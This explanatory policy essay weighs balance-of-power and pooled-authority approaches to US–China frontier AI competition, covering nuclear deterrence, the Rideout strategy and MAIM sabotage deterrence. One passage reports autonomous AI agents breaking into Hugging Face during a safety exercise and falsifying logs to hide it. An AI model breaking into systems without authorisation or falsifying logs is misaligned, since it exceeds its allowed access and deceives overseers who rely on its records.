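# Stabilising Military Competition Between States with Advanced AI: Balance of Power or Pooled Authority

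## What needs stabilising, and the two ways to do it

Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose AI that exists at a given time. The United States and China lead in building it, and both governments see it as a strategic advantage. Competition over it becomes dangerous when one government fears that a rival's lead will decide any later conflict, because that fear gives it a reason to arm faster or to attack while it still can. Writers on the subject propose two broad remedies. One is a balance of power, in which each state keeps its own AI and forces, and peace rests on the fact that no state can safely impose its will on the others because they can resist alone or together. The other is pooled authority, in which several states jointly own, command or license the most dangerous capabilities, so that none can use or develop them alone.

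Much of the worry concerns AI more capable than today's. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled humans at most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe how superintelligence might follow AGI quickly because AI would speed up AI research, and the better AI it produced would speed it up further. A state's small lead could then become a very large one. They cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, who gave a 50% chance of AI outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047, and note that the expected date has since moved earlier. They also think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, regardless of what American politicians believe.

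### How AI could change military power

The evidence is strongest for cyber operations. In 2026 nearly 700 autonomous agents built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report carried by the US government's international broadcaster, VOA. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. These incidents show that AI agents can break into real networks, but they don't show whether agents could disable the military networks of a prepared adversary. AI also helps defenders find and fix weaknesses in their own networks.

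Plans for autonomous forces are further along than the evidence that they give an advantage. Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, announced on 30 September that he would set up an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones, as Frudd reported in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (2026). Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, said in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that China's armed forces have sought to use AI to decide and act faster than their adversaries. Rendall and colleagues worry that faster forces leave leaders less time to think in a crisis, and that a state that is losing ground might hand even nuclear launch decisions to a machine. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating such decisions. Liao conceded that analysts still lack concrete scenarios of how an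 AI error would start or widen a war.

Faster weapons research remains a forecast. In *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI study, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) consider what would happen if by 2030 AI made progress in undersea sensing ten times faster. A decade of work would then produce what would once have taken a century. The US Navy is building twelve Columbia-class submarines, whose value depends on staying hidden. Before the last of them first went to sea, submarine detection would already be fifty years ahead of the level otherwise expected at the end of that submarine's working life. The tenfold figure is an assumption the study uses to show how badly military planning would fit such a pace.

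Submarines matter because they carry a large part of a state's second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. Some analysts fear that advanced AI could take away a rival's ability to retaliate, either by finding and destroying its submarines and mobile missile launchers or by making an impenetrable missile defence possible. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon doubts this, because he expects countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Others expect espionage to erase any lead before the leading state can use it. They may well be right about the technology, but a government that merely suspects its deterrent is about to fail may still be quicker to fire in a crisis.

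In February 2026, Pruet and colleagues thought that AI had not yet changed the foundations of national power, even though they roughly estimated that the United States already had more than five million AI processors. They wrote that either the models were not capable enough or people had not yet learned how to use so much machine output. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, told them that the military effect would depend less on the technology than on how well armed forces absorbed it. This judgement carries some weight because OpenAI sells AI and has no obvious interest in playing down its power, but it predates the agent intrusions later that year.

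AI capability is also hard to measure. Governments can count missile silos and aircraft from satellite images, but they have no comparable method for AI, and tests of it are imprecise. Two governments can look at the same evidence, disagree about who is ahead, and each enter a war expecting to win.

### Why fear of a lead can cause a war

Students of war described the **security dilemma** long before AI. When one state takes steps to protect itself, it makes others less safe, so they respond in kind. After the Soviet Union built missile defences around Moscow in the 1960s, the United States worried that too few of its missiles would get through. It put several warheads on each missile, which left the Soviet Union facing more warheads than before. A large data centre could start a similar cycle, because rivals cannot tell from outside whether its owner is developing tools to defend networks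 or to attack them.

**Deterrence** prevents an act by making it look unlikely to succeed or certain to bring punishment. Dense air defences deter a raid because the bombers would probably not reach their targets. Missile submarines deter a nuclear attack because a state that destroyed every airfield and silo on land would still face retaliation from the sea. Both depend on what the attacker believes, and a new technology can change those beliefs well before it changes the actual chances of success or retaliation.

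A **preventive attack** is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981 because its government expected the reactor to help Iraq build a nuclear weapon. Had Israel been responding to an Iraqi attack that was about to begin, the raid would have been pre-emptive. A preventive attack on a rival's AI programme might target a data centre or a chip factory, for much the same reason.

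Many preventive attacks stem from a **commitment problem**, in which a deal that both sides prefer to war fails because one of them will later have the power and the motive to break it. Some German leaders in 1914 reasoned this way about Russia, whose army and railways they expected to become too strong for them within about three years. Russia could have promised restraint, but no promise made in 1914 would have bound a much stronger Russia in 1917. In Fearon's model, the danger grows with the size and suddenness of the expected shift in power. Frontier AI could make such shifts both large and sudden. It might also ease the commitment problem. Rendall and colleagues note suggestions that AGI could help states monitor arms agreements and make binding commitments, though nobody has yet shown how a state would bind itself this way.

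### The range of arrangements

Between complete freedom and joint ownership lie several intermediate arrangements, and states can combine them.

| Arrangement | What each state keeps | What each state gives up | Example from outside AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unregulated balance | Its own forces, with no agreed limits | Nothing | US and Soviet nuclear forces in the 1950s |
| Alliance | Its own forces | Some freedom to stay out of an ally's war | NATO, since 1949 |
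| Communication | Its own forces, with no agreed limits | A little secrecy | The Washington–Moscow hotline of 1963 |
| Negotiated limits | Its own forces, up to a ceiling | The freedom to exceed that ceiling | The New START treaty, 2011 to 2026 |
| Joint ownership or command | Forces outside the arrangement | Independent use or development of the shared capability | The US plan of 1946 for an international atomic authority, which states never adopted |

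Divided power covers both friendly parity between states that talk often and Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposal in which rivals would sabotage any bid for AI dominance. Under pooled authority, a joint body might own the compute, meaning the specialised chips and data centres used to train and run AI. It might hold the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who copies them run it. Or it might own nothing and only license the largest projects.

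Arms control lies between the two positions, because states keep separate forces but agree to limit their weapons or how they use them. Under New START, the United States and Russia each commanded their own nuclear weapons, as in any balance of power, but each also accepted a limit of 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and agreed to admit the other's inspectors. The record of such treaties, which advocates of both positions claim as support, is poor evidence for pooling because each state kept control of its own forces. It is equally poor evidence that an unregulated balance is enough, because the states had agreed to limits.

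### Four tests of a durable settlement

A settlement can look successful for years and still be fragile. Four tests separate the lasting ones from the lucky ones:

1. It prevents war between the states that take part.
2. It restrains arming, so that members build less, or build more slowly, than they otherwise would.
3. It survives shifts in power, including those that a new technology brings about.
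4. It survives changes of government, so that a new leader who dislikes it still keeps to it or finds leaving too costly.

Arrangements often pass one test and fail another. The United States and the Soviet Union passed the first test by avoiding direct war for four decades, but failed the second as their combined arsenals grew to more than 60,000 warheads. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran restrained enrichment, but the United States left it in 2018 under a new president. For AI, the third test is probably the hardest, because a settlement between rough equals may have to hold after one of them has pulled far ahead.

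### The United States and China in late 2026

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks the United States is ahead in AI and China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Both governments are still competing. On 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, The Straits Times).

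Before 2026, the United States and China last held official talks on AI in May 2024, according to Xiao's *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026). In May 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing to hold a dialogue between the two governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). When Xi visited Washington in September, the two countries set up the dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) prints the relevant passages from both official texts, which match closely. The American text uses "super intelligence", or SI, where the Chinese text uses "AI". The Trump administration uses the term for AI of every kind, not just for AI that far exceeds humans.

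Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had said which events would trigger the channel or what notice each side would owe the other. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, narrowed the range of events a little in a speech on 10 November. He said the channel would alert each side to serious incidents, and that he expected the dialogue to include an exchange of practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The Treasury's text of the speech specified incidents involving either country's own models. It did not give a start date or explain how either side would handle an alert, as EconoTimes noted in *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026).

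Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, whom VOA also interviewed, pointed to serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo said both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, since officials cannot pass on warnings they have not received.

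Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The most specific result is an understanding on military AI, for which Bessent is the source. He told CNBC the next day that the two leaders had agreed that humans should take part in any military decision that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The first commitment is much broader than the second because it covers any decision, not only major actions. VOA found that no written statement released after the talks contains this agreement. In Xinhua's account, which Rediff relayed in *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi called for the two countries to keep AI under human control, a broader and vaguer aim. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, observed that neither side had explained how the rule would work.

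Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI at a press conference on 20 November but gave no details of their content or timing, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The four commitments in the declaration that the United States, China and Russia issued in Shenzhen covered nuclear security, energy, the United Nations and international courts, but not AI, according to STL.News's *Trump Reveals China Summit Results and AI Plans* (2026).

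The dialogue and the channel let the two governments communicate, but they set no limits on the AI that either state may build, train or deploy. The understanding on human involvement is the closest thing to a limit, but it is oral and undefined, and neither government has announced any way to check it. Although a working channel would not restrain arming, it could help prevent a war if it let one government explain that a rogue agent, not its armed forces, had broken into the other's network.

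Whether the channel lasts will depend on routine administrative matters. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, draw on the two countries' long-running military maritime talks and conclude that such exchanges survive when meetings are regular, the scope stays narrow and both sides benefit. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* adds that the channel needs agencies that can evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise follow-through. McGuire was less hopeful, and thought the modest results of September might already be close to the most the relationship could support.

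## The case for divided power: nuclear deterrence, parity and resilience

If McGuire is right that the United States and China can agree on little more than a dialogue and an incident channel, they will have to keep the peace mostly with what they already have, and both have nuclear weapons. A state that falls behind in AI but can still destroy its rival's cities remains very dangerous to attack. It can survive without winning the AI race, and its rival gains less by winning than many people suppose.

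Fearon makes this argument in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. He applies it to everything from current models to superintelligence, and claims that AGI will not make it much easier to take large amounts of territory from a nuclear-armed state. He builds on the Cold War strategist Thomas Schelling, who saw that nuclear weapons let a state devastate an enemy's population without first defeating its army. North Korea has about 7% as many people as the United States and a tiny economy. Before nuclear weapons, a country like that needed a powerful ally to hold off a determined great power, but North Korea can now deter an invasion alone. The United States has thousands more warheads, yet this lead has not made the Kim government give up its own. A state with an AGI-driven economic boom would be in much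 the same position towards a nuclear-armed rival as the United States is towards North Korea.

War would still be possible. Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the prize. A nuclear crisis is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of escalation, and the side that cares more can outbid a stronger opponent. If both sides care intensely, as they may over Taiwan, the crisis could end in nuclear war.

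### Why a disarming strike would be hard to trust

AGI would undo nuclear deterrence only if it gave its owner either a first strike that reliably disarmed the opponent or a nearly perfect defence. A disarming strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warhead stores at almost the same time. Thousands of sensors, missiles, programs and people would each have to work as intended, and the attacker could never rehearse the whole operation.

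AGI might build better simulations of such a strike, but they would still contain guesses about what the attacker most needs to know, and a leader would have no data for telling a good forecast from a misleading one. Greater intelligence also does not supply missing information. Fearon points out that if a general picks a line of attack by flipping a coin in a private room, no computer outside the room can predict the choice before the order goes out. Edward Geist, whose book on AI and nuclear war Fearon draws on, argues that merging the data from so many sensors may be computationally intractable even for a quantum computer.

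The defender can also make the attacker's task harder by multiplying decoys and by air-gapping its command systems, which means cutting every link between them and outside networks. If AI made submarines easy to find at sea, the United States, Russia and China could move their missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai respectively, beyond the reach of anti-submarine forces. Fearon credits this idea to Andrew Lim.

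Other writers take the threat to submarines more seriously. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point describes how very advanced AI might find them from minute temperature changes in the water or from their faint wakes. But it predicts a faster version of the old contest between hiding submarines and finding them, because AI would help both sides. Underwater drones could imitate a missile submarine's signature and draw the hunters away. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) adds that physics limits how much useful sound travels through churning seawater. All of these are forecasts, and the reassuring ones also assume that the defender has time to respond, since decoy drones would be little use if they arrived two years after the new sensors.

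### What it takes to destroy 300 warheads

An attacker would have to be extremely reliable to destroy every warhead in a large arsenal. Suppose the defender has 300 warheads and the attacker has the same chance, *p*, of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying them all is *p*³⁰⁰. If *p* is 99%, that chance is only 5%, and three warheads survive on average. If *p* is 99.9%, it rises to 74%. To be 95% sure of destroying them all, the attacker would need a failure rate of no more than about one in 5,800 per warhead.

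| Chance of destroying each target | All 300 warheads, each a separate target | All 15 submarines, with 20 warheads on each |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | About 1 in 5 million | 46% |
| 99% | 5% | 86% |
| 99.9% | 74% | 98.5% |
| 99.99% | 97% | 99.9% |

The low figures for separate warheads hold only if failures are independent. If the same 300 warheads are carried on 15 submarines, sinking one submarine destroys 20 of them. The attacker then needs only 15 successes, and with a 99% chance of each, its chance of destroying all the warheads rises from 5% to 86%. The defender's safety therefore depends less on how many warheads it owns than on how many separate targets an attacker must defeat.

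An attack on command networks could make all 300 warheads unusable at once. Suppose a cyberattack has a 50% chance of blocking every launch order. If it fails, the attacker still has its 5% chance of destroying all the warheads individually. The overall chance of no retaliation is then 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.05), or about 52%, roughly ten times the chance with the same missiles alone.

Fearon replies that this kind of attack would only delay retaliation. The defender would still have its warheads and could restore its communications unless the attacker first destroyed the weapons or overthrew the government. He recommends stricter air gaps and, for orders that must travel by radio, strong encryption combined with random codes on paper. He would be surprised if nobody could make those radio links impenetrable, but that is a hunch, and it is the weakest part of his case. Goldstein and Salib note that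 nobody can hack American nuclear weapons directly because the weapons are not on a network, but they accept that AI might get into the systems that transmit launch orders. As far as the public knows, only the president can order an American launch, so an assassination could delay retaliation too.

Shared failures can also ruin an attack. One error in the attacker's targeting software might spare all 300 warheads. A cautious leader would want to know how often the system fails and whether its failures happen one at a time or all at once, and could learn this only from realistic tests.

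### Missile defence

Fearon considers disarming strikes and missile defence separately, but an attacker could combine them, and then neither would have to be nearly perfect. If a strike destroyed each warhead with 99% probability, and a missile shield stopped each survivor with 90% probability, one warhead in a thousand would get through on average. The attacker's chance of escaping all retaliation would be 74%, the same as for a strike that was 99.9% effective by itself.

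Fearon thinks a state facing the shield would have too many ways round it. Hypersonic missiles and weapons in partial orbit can change course unpredictably, and cheap decoys multiply the objects that the shield must track. Crews could program the missiles in air-gapped rooms before launch, so an enemy would have no signal to hijack, although nobody could then redirect them. A state could also deliver nuclear weapons without missiles, by smuggling small bombs into a rival's cities or releasing underwater drones near the rival's ports. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences.

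These options support Fearon's conclusion, but they are also alarming. A government that hid bombs in foreign cities might restore deterrence, but it would also create new ways for a weapon to go off by accident or fall into other hands. Fearon acknowledges that even a partial weakening of existing deterrents could set off costly and dangerous arms races and changes in nuclear posture.

### Guessing at an intelligence nobody has met

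Rendall and colleagues suggest that people who speculate about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear deterrent may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. They argue that a threat can be probable even if it is hard to conceive of.

Fearon anticipated this kind of objection. He compares such debates to Calvinball, a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go, because for every countermeasure someone can imagine an AI that defeats it. He admits that he has no answer to an AGI that could brainwash or extort the people who control nuclear weapons, though he doubts that those weapons would then be among a country's five biggest problems. He also argues that anyone who assumes AGI would have unlimited powers should not want to race for it, because nobody could trust even their own government with it, and the logical policy would be to destroy all work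 on it everywhere. The gorilla comparison is a good reason to distrust Fearon's confidence about superintelligence, but it is a much weaker objection to his argument about AI that is merely far better than today's at tasks people already understand.

### When fear of losing the deterrent is enough

Karl Mueller, who wrote another chapter of the same volume, thinks beliefs about AGI will matter more for deterrence than the technology's actual progress. Like Rendall and colleagues, Miles Brundage, also a contributor, worries that a state may strike first because it fears for its deterrent. Fearon largely agrees that this danger exists, but he considers a premeditated first strike unlikely because few gains would justify the risk. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to fire.

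If the stronger side has a 99% chance of destroying each warhead, there is still a 95% chance that at least one survives, so it holds back. But the weaker side is left with a 5% chance of losing its entire deterrent, which few governments would accept. It may respond by letting more officers launch without orders from the top, or by automating retaliation. According to the Modern War Institute essay, North Korea stated in 2022 that it would launch automatically if an attack endangered its command system. Goldstein and Salib imagine "dead hand" systems that fire unless someone sends a coded signal at regular intervals, and even a hidden stockpile that a weak state could threaten to detonate in place to cause a nuclear winter. They call such measures extraordinarily dangerous because of the added risk of an accidental or rogue launch.

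Uncertainty can also restrain leaders. If AI fills satellite feeds with fake images and the sea with false submarines, a general who wants to strike first will trust the target list less. Nobody yet knows whether fear or doubt would influence leaders more in a real crisis.

Even a secure nuclear deterrent does not protect all of a state's interests. Sam Winter-Levy said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that nuclear deterrence does not end coercion between states or the risk of outright war. American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the invasion did not threaten the survival of the United States. Goldstein and Salib expect the same pattern with AGI. If the United States lost the AI race, it could still defend its territory, but it probably could not threaten nuclear war to stop China from expanding in the South China Sea. Divided power therefore offers much more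 to states with nuclear weapons than to those without them.

### The AGI Rideout strategy

Mueller has since turned his concern with perceptions into a policy for the United States. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, published by the research organisation RAND, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that an all-out race to AGI is dangerous in itself, and that it is driven by the expectation that whoever gets there first will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They draw on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry, when each superpower came to rely on forces that could survive an attack.

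Under this strategy, the United States would make its AI companies, data centres and supply chains more resilient and develop counters to rivals' new AI-enabled weapons. According to *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an anonymous blog review of the RAND paper, the measures include hardened infrastructure, spare capacity, dispersal and protection for key staff. The review also describes two new bodies, a National Intelligence Center for AI to watch rivals and a Strategic AI Response Agency to help the country react quickly.

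If a laboratory kept its model weights at several sites and had spare chips in another region, an attack on its main data centre might delay its work by weeks but could not end it. A rival that understood this would have less reason to attack. In a 2025 chapter, Mueller classes such measures as deterrence by denial, which he distinguishes from threats of punishment and offers of reassurance or reward. Denial is particularly useful against cyberattacks and covert sabotage because it works even if nobody can prove who was responsible. The counters to new weapons would deter a different act, an attempt to use a temporary advantage in AI for conquest or coercion.

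Frelinger and Mueller say that Rideout is not a plan for winning the race or for slowing it down. Racing works only if the United States reaches AGI first, the benefits come quickly and last, and no rival can attack in the meantime. Hardened data centres would be useful whether America or China arrived first, and whether AGI came in 2030 or 2050. If Fearon is right, the loser of the race would also still have a nuclear deterrent. Mueller's forecast makes the plan look more practical, since he does not expect AGI before the 2030s and thinks armed forces would need more than a few years to absorb it.

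Rideout differs sharply from MAIM, the proposal in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), because hardening makes the sabotage MAIM relies on less effective. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* is closer to Rideout in spirit, combining resilience with mutual restraint and assurance as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

The anonymous reviewer's main objection is that AI which rapidly improved itself might leave a resilient country permanently behind, even if its laboratories survived every attack. Rideout's only answer is the nuclear deterrent. The reviewer also sees a contradiction in doubting that states can detect a rival's approach to AGI while relying on a new agency to detect its dangerous uses. This second objection is less damaging, because a new weapon usually needs factories, trials and training, all of which spies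 can look for.

China's reaction is a bigger problem. American officials may regard hardened data centres as defensive, but Beijing could see them as preparation for a confrontation in which the United States expects to withstand retaliation. This ordinary security dilemma is why Mazarr's emphasis on assurance matters. The plan may also cost more than its supporters suggest. According to *Analytical Evaluation Report*, Frelinger and Mueller call it relatively cheap, but holding chips in reserve keeps laboratories from using them for research.

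### Does parity bring peace?

Fearon's argument does not require states to be equally powerful. North Korea is far weaker than the United States but is still safe from invasion. Many supporters of a balance of power also claim that rough equality itself discourages war, but scholars have disagreed about this for decades.

Kenneth Waltz gave the best-known defence of balancing in his 1979 book *Theory of International Politics*. States with no government above them tend to build up their own strength or join allies against a threatening power. Waltz thought a world with two great powers was steadier than one with several because each watches the other closely and relies mainly on its own efforts, so neither is likely to misjudge who its opponent is or be dragged into war by an ally. The long peace between Washington and Moscow fits this view, but it is a single case, and both sides had nuclear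 weapons for most of it, so it is unclear how much of the peace came from parity. Waltz later put great weight on nuclear weapons, arguing that a small force that can survive an attack is enough to deter a much larger one.

The conclusion of power-transition theory is nearly the opposite. A.F.K. Organski, who introduced the theory in 1958, argued that peace is most secure when one satisfied state is clearly dominant, because weaker states know they would lose a war and the dominant state has little need to fight one. The danger comes when a dissatisfied challenger becomes equally powerful. Organski and Jacek Kugler tested the idea in *The War Ledger* in 1980, measuring power by national output. Among the leading contenders, they found major wars only where one was overtaking another, and then in only about half the cases. They had only a handful of wars to study, so interpreting one or two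 differently would noticeably change the result.

Stuart Bremer's 1992 article *Dangerous Dyads* covered a far larger sample, made up of every pair of states in each year from 1816 to 1965. This gave him about 200,000 observations but fewer than a hundred outbreaks of war. He tested seven possible influences on war, separately and together, and measured relative power with an index of population, industry and military strength. War was less likely when one state was at least about ten times stronger than the other, which counts against the claim that parity brings peace.

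The effect was modest, however. Bremer ranked it fifth of the six conditions that mattered, behind a shared border, the lack of an alliance, the lack of an advanced economy and the lack of democracy, and ahead only of the presence of a major power. Preponderance may also keep the peace because weak states give in, which is a bad outcome for them. Most of the 150 years he studied came before any state had a secure second-strike force, so his results are little evidence of whether such forces would make parity safer.

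Robert Powell offered a reason for these mixed findings in his 1996 article *Stability and the Distribution of Power*. In his model, two states bargain over a set of benefits, such as territory, and either can try to impose a settlement by force. The risk of war depends on the gap between each state's power and the share of the benefits it already has.

Suppose two states divide 100 units of benefit equally, and a war would cost each the equivalent of 10 units. If each has a 50% chance of winning everything, war is worth 50 − 10 = 40 to each, so both prefer the 50 they have. Now suppose AI raises one state's chance of winning to 80%. War is now worth 70 to that state, and it will demand a larger share. Its rival could keep the peace by conceding 20 units, but it does not know exactly what war would cost the challenger. If the true cost were 20, conceding 10 would be enough. The rival may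 therefore offer only 10 to save the other 10, and this leads to war if the challenger's cost is actually 10. In Powell's model, the risk of war grows as the gap between the distribution of power and the distribution of benefits widens.

If the stronger state had held 80 units from the start, it would have had no reason to attack despite its 80% chance of victory, because war was worth only 70 units to it. A very unequal world can therefore be as peaceful as an equal one if the division of benefits matches the division of power. By this logic, a sudden change in AI capability would be more dangerous for the United States and China than a stable inequality, especially if neither were willing to renegotiate disputes such as Taiwan.

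Nuclear weapons change the calculation by making war more destructive. If all-out war caused losses worth 150 units, even certain victory would leave the winner 50 units worse off than if it had never owned anything. An AI that could prevent retaliation would both increase its owner's chance of winning and remove most of those losses. For a state that is behind in AI, a few dozen warheads that can survive an attack may therefore be worth more than equality in chips or models.

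## Deterrence by threatening to sabotage a rival's AI projects

A government that doubts its nuclear weapons would survive a rival's AI may want to stop the rival's work early rather than wait to see what it builds. In March 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a form of deterrence based on this impulse, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, states would not bid for AI dominance because they would expect rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeded.

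### From spying to missile strikes

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang see two reasons for a state to sabotage a rival's AI project. A rival that controlled a superintelligence could threaten the survival of every other state, and losing control of one would endanger everyone, including the rival's allies. They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their own successors without human direction. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, distinguish this from current research, in which AI only assists.

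Under MAIM, sabotage would escalate in steps. A state would first spy on its rival to learn how far it had got. It might then interfere covertly with the training of a model, and after that move to open cyberattacks. These early steps are meant to warn the rival as well as delay it. The last resort would be a physical strike on data centres or the power plants that supply them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds the supply chain for AI chips to the possible targets.

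They also propose ways to keep sabotage from escalating. The rival governments would discuss the steps in advance, so that neither mistook limited sabotage for the start of a war. They would build large data centres far from cities, where an attack would kill fewer civilians. They would avoid fortifying AI projects so heavily that a rival saw no options but surrender or a major attack. Agreed inspections would gradually replace spying. Frelinger and Mueller recommend the opposite approach to fortification in their Rideout strategy.

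### A description of the present or a plan for the future

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang claim that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers and that states can make it a stable regime. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, complain that the proposal blurs these two claims, and they assess only whether the world will in fact work as MAIM describes. The proposers put the first claim more cautiously in TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, where they expected MAIM to "become the default regime".

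Most of the evidence for the first claim is about what states could do. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that frontier data centres are too large and too hot to bury easily, that security at most laboratories is lax, and that a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Intelligence agencies and cyber commands already have orders to spy on rivals and prepare attacks. All this makes sabotage feasible, but deterrence also requires each government to expect it. Wildeford and Delaney observe that governments still regard training a large model as normal business and firing missiles at a data centre as outrageous.

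Governments would have to do much more for the second claim to hold. A commenter defending MAIM on Wildeford and Delaney's essay wrote that states would have to keep their projects vulnerable even as the technology changed. If AI came to need fewer chips, states might still agree to keep those chips in a few large sites. A state might also threaten to sabotage a rival's underground data centre while it was under construction.

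### What the threat needs in order to work

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* names two requirements for stability: each side must see enough of the other's work, and each must be able to sabotage it. Deterrence also needs a shared threshold and some restraint, which makes four conditions:

1. Each state can observe its rival's progress early enough to act.
2. Both states know roughly what would provoke an attack.
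3. Sabotage sets the target back by more time than the attacker needs.
4. States leave a rival alone if it stays below the threshold, and stop attacking once it backs down.

Suppose the United States is two months ahead of China, and China sabotages its leading project. If the damage delays the project by three months, China ends up one month ahead. If engineers repair it in one month, the United States keeps a one-month lead, and China has revealed a method of attack that American engineers can now block.

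| What happens | Time the US loses | Time China loses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sabotage | None | None | US two months ahead |
| Damage that engineers repair quickly | One month | None | US one month ahead |
| Serious damage | Three months | None | China one month ahead |
| Serious damage and equal retaliation | Three months | Three months | US two months ahead |

If the attack succeeds, China is in front, and the United States has the same reason to sabotage China that China had to sabotage it. If the United States retaliates equally, both projects lose three months and the original lead returns. Someone worried about the dangers of a fast race may welcome the delay, and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) counts this mutual slowing as an advantage of deterrence over racing. But a government that attacked to escape second place would have taken a great risk and still be second.

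### Recognising a bid for dominance

Chips and data centres are the easiest parts of an AI programme to watch, but they can be poor guides to its progress. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released its R1 model in January 2025. The company had spent much less than American laboratories had on comparable models, and it credited better algorithms for part of the saving. The release surprised senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations, and satellite photographs of data centres would not have warned them.

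Arnold sees three further obstacles. A breakthrough might be over before spies could report it. The work is spread across many laboratories, at least a dozen of them in the United States. And spying can provoke a rival, because research copied to judge a laboratory's progress could also help the spying state catch up. A state that fears sabotage also has good reason to understate its progress, so its rivals may distrust even accurate evidence that it is behind.

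Observers could therefore miss a real bid for dominance or see one that does not exist. For example, China might stockpile chips for a national cloud service, and Washington might conclude that it was racing to superintelligence. False alarms could outnumber correct ones even if intelligence were good. Suppose a rival has a 5% chance of making a bid in any year, and analysts detect 90% of bids but raise a false alarm in 10% of years without one. Over a century, they would raise an average of 4.5 correct alarms and 9.5 false ones, so about two-thirds of their alarms would be false.

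Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They are right that frightened states might attack on bad evidence under any policy. But the policy affects how much harm a false alarm does. Sabotaging a rival in response could start a war, whereas moving one's own model weights to a safer site would only waste some money.

Another difficulty is setting the threshold for sabotage. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps, and Wildeford and Delaney doubt that China could say which step crossed the threshold. Hendrycks and Khoja propose recursion as the threshold and argue that it need not be exact. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. This is weak evidence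 that an inexact threshold deters attacks, since perhaps nobody wanted to take down the grid. Recursion could also begin gradually, as a laboratory handed its research to AI one task at a time.

David Abecassis, another critic, thinks recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too quickly for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give months to years, and that better monitoring would let states agree on an earlier threshold with more room for error. The speed matters because a government that needed three weeks to confirm its intelligence and decide could not stop a two-week process in time, even if the threshold were perfectly clear.

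### Whether sabotage would stop a determined state

Wildeford and Delaney expect a state to rebuild what it loses. It could move training to another site, spread it over many smaller ones or put its data centres underground. Hendrycks and Khoja think such protection would take considerable time and divert money and effort that the state needs for research. On this view, the threat of an attack slows the project down even if no attack happens.

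Better protection for laboratories could also make MAIM more dangerous. If laboratories could resist cyberattacks and covert interference, rivals would lose the milder options that are supposed to prevent a war and could threaten only missile strikes. *Against racing to AGI* considers that situation dangerously unstable.

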